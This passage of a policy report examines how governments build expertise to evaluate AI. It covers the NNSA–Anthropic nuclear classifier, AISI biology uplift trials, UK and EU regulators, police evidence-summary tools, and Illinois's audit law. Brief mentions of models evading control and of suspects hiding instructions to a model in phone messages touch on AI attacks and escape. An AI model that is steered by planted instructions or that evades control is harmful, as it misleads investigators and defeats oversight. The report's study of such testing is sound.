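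After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic started to build a filter for nuclear conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* is the fullest public account of this work. NNSA staff used what they had learned to list signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a security classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company's engineers then turned it into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does.

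The NNSA and Anthropic could not share their best evidence when testing the classifier, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead. The NNSA supplied some examples, Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from them, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled each one correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and they repeated the cycle, though the company found this cooperation harder than the engineering.

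Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025, 16 months after the testing began. Anthropic also offered to share the method with other developers.

### What 96% accuracy means

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. In a set of 300, that is about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones.

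Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show how often the filter will wrongly flag ordinary users' conversations. With no false alarms in 80, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% (one-sided 95% confidence). If it is 1%, and 100 in every million conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful, the filter would catch about 95 of the harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The public accounts don't include a detection rate for real conversations, which would be hard to measure, or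 what the NNSA learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge.

The partnership was also vulnerable to political disputes. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to drop its limits on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

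A quarrel between Anthropic and the government over military contracts put the AI tests for nuclear weapons knowledge at risk, although the tests protected the public whichever side was right. Relations have since improved. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a $150m commitment to a federal science programme and an expanded agreement with the government's purchasing agency, both from October 2026. It is unclear whether the tests ever stopped.

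### TRAINS: specialists from across government

The US testing centre is too small to cover every kind of weapon itself. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They contribute specialists and equipment, and work together on testing and attacking models.

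TRAINS was still running in May 2026, with participants from more than ten agencies. That month NIST wrote that evaluators from across government could join the centre's tests, including in classified environments, and that they regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. These statements predate the centre's latest change of name and the order to pause its public reports, so they don't show what has happened since.

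Membership of TRAINS is also weak evidence of capacity. CISA belonged from the start through its parent department, yet it had to wait for access to Claude Mythos Preview. There are some signs of specialist work. For example, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on biological testing with the centre.

### How AISI tests chemistry and biology

AISI has its own team for this work. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in chemistry and one in biology, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience set the human baseline, scoring 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models passed the biology baseline in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored 60% above it, or about 61%.

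Short questions can't show whether a model can plan a whole experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how AISI tests models as scientific assistants on longer work. In one kind of task, the model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two AI graders mark the protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential and would fail. AISI then had a selection of protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the marking scheme. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

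Other questions imitate a beginner asking for help when an experiment goes wrong, sometimes with a photograph. Every frontier model that AISI tested in 2025 beat the experts at written troubleshooting, and in mid-2025 models also overtook the experts on questions with photographs. The models were weaker at designing a piece of DNA from start to finish. They could find the parts but often failed to join them in the right order.

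The team has since begun to study specialist biological models as well as chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's blog lists two studies from October 2026. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild a published biological tool from limited information, which would make restricting access to the original less effective.

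### On paper and in the laboratory

Uplift studies find large effects on written tasks. In an AISI study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would put the AI group at about 54%.

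*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found something similar on eight computer-based benchmarks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The researchers randomly gave half of the 153 participants access to the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The others had the internet without AI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, without instructions, on five tasks that represented the work of making a virus. Assessors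 judged the results without knowing which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. Participants with AI still got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The models gave good instructions for routine work but often named the wrong materials for a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

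The result rules out a very large effect in mid-2025, but not a moderate one. Because so few people finished, AI would have had to roughly triple the completion rate, to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

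AISI is more positive about how much AI helps with laboratory work. It reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in the one task where they could check. AISI has not published figures for its claim, and the link it reports may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. For now, Hong and colleagues' published trial deserves more weight, though the models it tested are well over a year old.

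It also tested only beginners. Trained biologists may gain more from AI because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview gave some support to this. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people without the skills to make such weapons, but it was less sure about experts. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

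### Who can mark the answers?

On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%. An expert who gets most of these questions wrong would struggle to mark a model's answers without help.

In practice, grading becomes difficult gradually. Marking an answer is easier than writing one, so a grader with a good reference answer can mark a reply they couldn't have written. This stops working when the AI proposes something better than the reference answer, or something nobody has tried. The grader may then mark a good idea as a mistake, and the test will understate the danger.

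**Laboratory trials** don't depend on a grader's beliefs, because the experiment either works or fails. Not all of them involve beginners and take months. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with biologists who could code on three computer-based tasks, and the agents beat the median expert on all three. The researchers then ran one model's instructions on a laboratory robot in three experiments, and the DNA came out as intended. But testers can't responsibly build a weapon to see whether a model's plan works. They have to use harmless substitutes, and they need weapons specialists to judge how good those substitutes are.

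Panels of graders help if the graders make different mistakes. The table shows how often a majority vote is right when each grader judges independently.

| One grader is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% |

When answers go beyond the field's common knowledge, graders may share the same wrong belief, and a larger panel will then only add confidence to the wrong grade. A better approach is to choose graders with different specialities and look closely at the answers they disagree on. Outside graders can also be hired for a single study. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which the consultancy Deloitte used a detailed scheme to mark plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The report found such a trial at only one of the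 seven companies it examined.

AI models that grade other models' answers are cheap and fast. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute published a statistical method for checking how reliable these graders are. But comparing their marks with human marks can't show that the graders are right when the humans are wrong, and the graders may make the same errors as the model they are marking. It is safer to use AI to break an answer into claims that a specialist can look up or a laboratory can test.

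A sensible arrangement would have AI graders mark every answer, specialists review the disputed and surprising ones, and a laboratory test a random sample. The sample has to be random because an error that every grader makes will never cause a dispute.

### Borrowing, sharing and hiring specialists

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small pilot with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. The trial by Hong and colleagues took nearly eight months from the first session to publication. Its 153 participants could each attend up to 156 hours, so at an assumed $25 an hour their time alone could cost almost $600,000. A government can't run a trial like this for every model, but it could run one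 a year and use cheaper tests in between to judge whether the result still holds.

Whether a government should borrow specialists or hire them depends partly on how often it needs them. If a specialist spends two weeks on each model, testing five models a year would take about $67,000 of their time, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year per employee. That favours a secondment or a short loan, though a loan leaves the lending agency without its specialist. Testing fifteen models, about AISI's yearly number, would take about $200,000 of the specialist's time. With the work of writing new tests added, a permanent post makes sense.

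Governments can quickly hire permanent specialists in fields where expertise exists outside the public sector. AISI published its first chemical and biological results in May 2024, six months after its launch. Its biologists can write new tests without asking another department for staff time, and they can apply what they learned from problems with earlier ones.

A joint team suits the nuclear field better. A specialist who leaves a weapons laboratory for a testing institute may lose touch with the secret work that makes their judgement valuable, and the institute would need its own secure buildings. The NNSA kept its people and secrets where they were and shared only the list of warning signs. Getting from the first tests to a filter took 16 months, but the partners spent much of that time working out how to cooperate, so a second developer should need less.

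If a new model causes alarm, the agency that lent specialists to the testers will want them back just when the testers need them most. No agreement to share specialists fully removes this problem.

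## Sector regulators in Britain and Europe: central experts or expertise in every agency

Only a few agencies know about weapons, so a testing institute can borrow their specialists. Everyday uses of AI involve many more fields. A hospital may use a model to draft radiology reports, a bank to assess loans and a police force to summarise evidence, and each answers to different authorities.

Sector regulators know their fields but have few AI specialists. A central testing body has the specialists, but they may not know how a hospital ward or a police station works. An AI team in every agency would combine both kinds of knowledge, if enough specialists were available. Ten specialists for each of 13 regulators would be 130 people, more than AISI employs.

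### Britain relies on its existing regulators

By 2022 the British government had told existing regulators to oversee AI where people use it, and with a light touch, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the country's AI policy. Later ministers kept this approach. In July 2025 Lord Vallance told Parliament that "expert existing regulators" should oversee the great majority of AI systems.

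Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported in 2026 that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none specialises in it. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes objects in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that many regulators without AI experience "in reality look like no competent regulator at all".

The government had early warning of the problem in 2022, when it received *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study it had commissioned from The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The study drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes about overseeing other organisations' AI and using AI in their own work. Many regulators had barely started on either task. They lacked skills and money, coordinated poorly with one another and struggled to recruit and keep specialists.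 The staff wanted shared training, a common vocabulary and a map of where each sector was using AI.

The Turing Institute proposed a common hub, with voluntary membership, that would pool people and tools, look out for new risks and train regulators' staff. A politically independent centre of excellence in AI would host it. That description fits the Turing Institute itself, so its researchers had an interest in the proposal. Their diagnosis still seems sound, because regulators gave Parliament much the same account four years later, at a hearing in February 2026, and called for closer cooperation and more money.

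### The £10m fund

In February 2024 the UK government announced £10m to help regulators develop AI skills, research and practical tools, according to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Split equally between 13 regulators, this would have been about £770,000 each, enough to pay for roughly three specialists for one year at the Institute for Progress's cost per head.

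The money was slow to arrive. In a later parliamentary answer, posted by Parallel Parliament, a minister said officials were still working out how to distribute it. They expected to open the fund that summer and allocate the money over two financial years.

In September 2025 the UK government announced £2.7m for regulators' AI capability (*Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*). A month later the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), which works to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology, described an AI Capability Fund worth up to £3.6m, covering several of the same projects. It is unclear whether the £10m became this fund. If it did, regulators received little more than a third of the original sum.

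The Turing study's distinction between overseeing AI and using it helps to show what the fund bought.

| Recipient | Project | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | Analyse accident reports; help with drone approvals | Using AI |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Speed up funding for energy infrastructure | Using AI |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators | Build a digital library of rules | Explaining rules to businesses |
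| Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator | Prepare for real-world tests of AI data protection technology | Overseeing AI |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Run supervised trials of AI for nuclear sites | Overseeing AI |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit | Research rules for off-road driverless vehicles | Overseeing AI |

Regulators who use AI may learn about its faults, and the Turing study recommended building the abilities to use and regulate AI together. But a tool that reads accident reports does little to help the aviation regulator judge an AI system in a cockpit. The nuclear project is closer to evaluation. ONR received £261,028 for a seven-month study, from September 2025 to March 2026, of systems that interpret images and classify data (ONR, 2025). The grant would pay for about one specialist for a year, and such a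 short project is a poor basis for hiring anyone permanently.

The government has continued to ask regulators for plans. In January 2026 the technology secretary wrote to 19 of them asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI, according to a parliamentary answer from Narayan.

### A financial regulator and a medical one

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks and other financial firms treat their customers, has run supervised trials since 2016, when it opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). In 2025 it also started AI Live Testing, which supports firms that are ready to use an AI system in the market. FCA staff can bring knowledge that a general AI tester lacks, such as how to tell when an accurate and polite chatbot is steering customers towards an unsuitable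 loan.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI products that may count as medical devices. The first projects included software for writing radiology reports and for planning cancer patients' care. A second phase, announced in October 2025, includes AI assistants for doctors. The MHRA wants to establish when such an assistant goes from taking notes to helping with a diagnosis, because stricter rules may then apply. An AI engineer can list what the assistant does, but deciding which functions amount to diagnosis takes medical and legal knowledge.

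The MHRA is also piloting AI tools to help its own experts assess clinical trials and license medicines, with people making every decision.

These schemes show that both regulators can organise trials, but they don't show how many of their staff could test a model without the developer's help. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, found that some regulators had been slower than others to respond to AI.

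### The case for central testing in the police

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the skills needed to test general-purpose AI in police work are too scarce to reproduce in each of the 43 forces in England and Wales.

Someone building an older, single-purpose system, such as one for facial recognition, has to define the task, collect labelled examples and count the errors, and can then compare error rates between ethnic groups. This work produces much of the evidence about the system's safety. To use a general-purpose model, a police force only has to write a prompt. Testing becomes optional because nobody has to decide what a correct answer would look like.

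Police guidance mostly relies on expert evaluation and human review. Relins and Birks doubt that either works for general-purpose AI. Experts have no agreed criteria or methods, and few have experience testing these models in use. An officer who wants to check an AI summary properly has to read the evidence, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Relins and Birks would therefore pause the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is evidence from specific police tasks. An independent body would gather that evidence, decide which uses to allow, and suspend permission if a new model version made the old evidence unreliable. It would have to publish its methods and findings in detail, because hardly anyone else would have the skill to check its work.

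The argument about scarcity is persuasive, because fifty specialists shared equally among 43 forces would give each force barely more than one. That person would have to design tests, analyse the results, attack the model and question the supplier's claims, and the force would lose all of this expertise when they left.

But Relins and Birks also say that findings from one setting transfer poorly to the next, and that the danger of an output depends on who reads it and what they decide. If so, central testing looks harder, because the results of a central test of a summary tool may not hold in a force with different records or habits. The testers would still need to run trials inside forces, and would need officers to explain what the testers were seeing.

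The proposal partly allows for this, because the new body would cover only policing. It would serve all 43 forces centrally but be more specialised than AISI. It would also have to train many of its own staff, since, according to the paper, few people have the right experience. A complete pause could slow that training. Trials on closed cases would be a reasonable compromise, because they would use real evidence without affecting a live investigation.

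### PoliceAI

Until recently, chief constables arranged most police AI themselves and paid for it from their ordinary budgets, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*. In January 2026 the government announced a national centre to test tools and make approved ones available to every force. The £115m in the title of the announcement, Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), also covers other projects, so the centre itself received less.

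The centre, PoliceAI, opened in June with £75m over three years. It has about 50 staff, some with police experience and some with AI expertise, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The budget comes to about £500,000 a year per employee, so much of it presumably goes on tools, pilots and contractors.

PoliceAI's early projects include software that prepares and checks case files, tools for searching CCTV, and a unit that helps police forces deal with criminals' use of AI. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the UK government also promised a public register of the AI tools that forces use, with a first version by autumn 2026.

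PoliceAI pools scarce skills much as Relins and Birks want, but it lacks the independence they call for. It grew out of the police chiefs' own AI programme, the Home Office funds it, and its job is to spread AI through policing. Neither launch announcement mentions a power to stop a force from using a tool.

The timetable also creates pressure to approve. During 2026–27, up to ten forces are to try tools that sort and summarise digital evidence. The government plans to extend the tools to all forces in 2027, a date it set before the pilots had produced results. To show what AI can do, it cited a kidnapping case in which a tool reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. The case shows that the tool was fast and found something useful, but not how much it missed.

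The government has promised independent tests for accuracy and bias, building on its approach to live facial recognition. That approach will need a lot of adaptation, because a face match is either right or wrong, whereas a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

### Testing a tool that summarises evidence

Suppose a police force wants to use a general-purpose model to turn hundreds of pages of statements, phone messages and CCTV logs into a two-page summary. A supervisor would read the summary before deciding what to investigate next, and a prosecutor might read it before deciding whether to bring charges.

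A central tester could write 200 imaginary case files, each with ten important facts that the summary ought to include. If the tool left out 60 of the 2,000 facts, its omission rate would be 3%. That sounds low, but if omissions were independent, the share of summaries missing at least one important fact would be:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

The tester could also give the same files to experienced officers and count their omissions, since a tool that misses some details may still do better than a tired detective. To check for bias, the tester could change only the suspect's name and see whether the model described the same behaviour as "distressed" in one version and "aggressive" in the other.

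Relins and Birks say that accuracy cannot be measured when a model can write almost anything. These tests suggest it can be measured in part, though they would miss other faults, such as a summary that includes every important fact but emphasises the wrong ones.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the tool omit or invent facts? | Central tester | Case files with known contents |
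| Does its wording change with the suspect's ethnicity? | Central tester | Pairs of otherwise identical files |
| Can a suspect hide instructions to the model in a phone message? | Central tester | Skilled attackers |
| Does a new version of the model behave differently? | Central tester | The same tests, run again |
| Which omissions could make a trial unfair? | Police and legal specialists | Knowledge of evidence law |
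| Do officers go back to the original evidence? | The force, with outside observers | Time watching officers at work |
| What error rate is acceptable, and who answers for mistakes? | Sector regulator | Legal authority and public trust |

The work overlaps in places. For example, legal specialists would have to help choose the ten important facts. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might undermine their case, and an AI engineer could mistake a witness's first, slightly different description of an attacker for a minor detail when it could decide the trial.

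Local knowledge also determines how much checking is practical. If reading a full file takes six hours and reading the summary takes 20 minutes, checking every summary against its file would save no time. Fully checking one file in 20, chosen at random, would add an average of 18 minutes per case and still save more than five hours. The force would learn how often the summaries are wrong, but the checks would not protect defendants in the other 19 cases. Somebody with authority over policing has to decide whether that level of checking is enough for an early review of the evidence, and whether a charging decision needs more.

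It is not obvious who that should be. The College of Policing sets professional standards, but it also hosts PoliceAI, so it would be judging tools that its own centre promotes.

### National authorities in the EU

The EU divides the work similarly. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Developers generally have to show that these systems meet the rules but don't need a public authority's approval before selling them. The authorities therefore need people who can find faults in products already on the market.

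Each member state must also provide an AI sandbox. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a deadline of 2 August 2026. Developers use sandboxes to prepare evidence on accuracy, security, human oversight and protection against bias. According to Ahern, supervising that work takes people who can judge test results and training data, and who understand both product safety and fundamental rights. They may deal with a recruitment tool one month and a university admissions system the next.

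The same authorities have to advise companies, supervise them and enforce the law. Some have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. Nineteen of the 27 EU member states had financial technology sandboxes in 2024, so some of their officials have experience with supervised trials, though those trials mostly covered a narrower set of risks.

Sandboxes are an expensive way to help a few companies, yet the Act requires authorities to keep up with demand. Ahern also warns that countries may interpret the rules differently, and that developers may then choose the most convenient sandbox. Other developers may not apply, because a sandbox can't relax the Act's rules or give a product a presumption of compliance. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board to coordinate the national schemes more firmly, but does not propose a single central sandbox.

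By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. The number has probably risen since. However, a country can name a contact point without employing anyone able to test an AI system.

National authorities now have more time to prepare, because the EU has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. If each member state hired ten specialists, the total would be 270, more than seven times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit. Smaller countries could manage with fewer specialists by running a joint sandbox, which the Act allows, or by sharing technical tests and leaving questions of national law and local practice to their own officials.

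### Mixed arrangements and their results

Britain's main attempt to combine regulators' expertise is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which began in 2020. Its members are the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. In April 2024 they opened the AI and Digital Hub, a year-long pilot described in Freshfields' *Turning regulatory clarity into a competitive edge*. A company whose product fell under several regulators could get free, informal advice from all of them together.

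The DRCF concluded that the hub was valuable to both companies and regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025). But the DRCF was assessing its own project, and the hub gave advice about rules, so its success is weak evidence that a similar team could test AI systems. The hub has led to further joint work. The DRCF has opened a Thematic Innovation Hub, according to its *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, and received £800,000 for its digital library, about three times ONR's grant for nuclear trials.

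In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, where companies could try out AI products that existing rules might hold back. It asked the public whether the government or the regulators should run the lab, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI Growth Lab* (2025). Regulators would be better at spotting which rules protect people from real harm, while a central team could more easily handle a product that falls under several regulators.

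The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator, partly because no body coordinates the existing ones. It also objects that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reported that the committee's 20 recommendations include duties on developers to look for and prevent harm. These duties would help sector regulators even without a new central body, because a hospital or police force can control how its staff use a model but can rarely correct a fault in the model itself.

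Financial sandboxes have the longest record of results. Ahern reports that they tend to coincide with higher investment in financial technology, but that evidence on competition is mixed and there is little research on how well sandboxes work. Higher investment also doesn't show whether officials became better at finding faulty products. PoliceAI's pilots could provide more direct evidence if independent readers compared a random sample of the original files with the AI summaries and published the errors before the national rollout in 2027.

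## Outside evaluators and auditors: Illinois's audit law and Europe's draft requirements

A government that can't hire enough testers can require developers to pay outside auditors. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to do this, with a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California and New York already had laws covering the same companies, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond both.

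### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it responds. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied.

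The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and does not test the model. If the framework promises ten attempts at each hacking task and the company made ten, the auditor can report compliance, even though a model could fail all ten attempts at a task and still have a 26% success rate on it. The law sets neither the number of attempts nor the result that should stop a release.

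The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, public reports about new models and honest statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents is in another section, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported every serious incident it should have. OpenAI's failure to file formal reports on two incidents in Europe suggests this is worth checking.

The law's list of risks is shorter than the EU's. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The list covers expert-level help with weapons, models that evade control, and cyber attacks or certain other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A model's attack on a hospital therefore seems to fall outside the list if a criminal directs it.

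An auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

### What the state can read and challenge

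Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read it on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the audit's methods. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If these officials ask for the report itself, the developer may still redact trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed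 and why, as far as it safely can.

The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests, which implies that officials may sometimes hold them. But it doesn't give officials a clear right to demand either. An official who suspected that a redaction hid a failed test would have to persuade the developer to reveal the redacted text or, presumably, seek it through a court.

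Only the attorney general can sue for penalties for breaking the audit and framework requirements, which are at most $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500m, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Like the AI Office, the state would need staff who could defend a technical judgement in court.

Illinois could afford to hire such people because the agency charges large developers for the cost of running the law. Four specialists would cost about $1.4m a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each. If seven developers split that equally, each would pay $200,000, or 0.04% of the lowest revenue at which the law applies. However, the law doesn't set a minimum number of staff or require any of them to know how to evaluate a model.

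### Two states that rely on reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and identical reports on new models.

New York came close to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among developers' duties under the act. The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, moved closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, New York's final version does not require such an audit.

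| State | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No published figure known |
| New York | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | First full-time employee announced in September 2026; fees on developers |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 72 hours | No staff number in the law; fees on developers |

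The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the fees and the faster deadline, among other features, as improvements on California's law. New York's office can also make rules. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). His experience is useful for checking whether companies have filed what they should, but the office would need other specialists to judge a hacking test or a claim about biological weapons. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

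New York is adding to this capacity. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had created a unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate possible harms. The same month, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposal for audits by independent, state-licensed auditors. New York could then reject a weak auditor before an audit began, which Illinois cannot do, but it would need people who could identify weak applicants.

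### Europe's proposed scores for evaluators

Under the EU AI Office's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models should in many cases use qualified, independent outside evaluators. The Office wants a system for scoring these evaluators and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the discussion.

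Under the proposal, evaluators must know the field, be skilled in testing models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were generally positive but raised some concerns and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office had chosen the experts partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some were presumably commenting on criteria that it would later use to score them.

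The workshop report, published in October, is not binding. It gives the Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. A developer would not break the law merely by hiring a low-scoring evaluator, but it might have trouble persuading the Office to rely on the results. The scores could therefore affect whom companies hire.

The proposal also applies only to evaluators whom developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued before the workshop, excluded the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations. A binding law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), has governed their selection and appointment since 10 August.

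The Office has since turned to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. It asked in the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November how long these evaluators should stay, what they may publish, whether they should wait before taking certain jobs, and whether a regulator should grade them. It will discuss these questions at a workshop in January 2027.

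The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for editorial control, the same access as a company's senior risk staff, and protection from retaliation. It would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with the company, whereas SB 315 bars a "financial interest", which may not cover a separate consulting contract. Several signatories lead organisations that could get more work from embedded evaluation, but the letter calls it a complement to wider outside oversight, not a replacement.

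### How much access an evaluator needs

An independent expert can still miss a danger if the company restricts the test too tightly. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
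|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send prompts and read the output | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": see some internal data and train the model further | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | A large improvement in capability |
| AL3 | "White-box": see and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

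The boundaries between types of access are less strict than their names suggest. Even black-box access may include the model's written reasoning and a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. This helps an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

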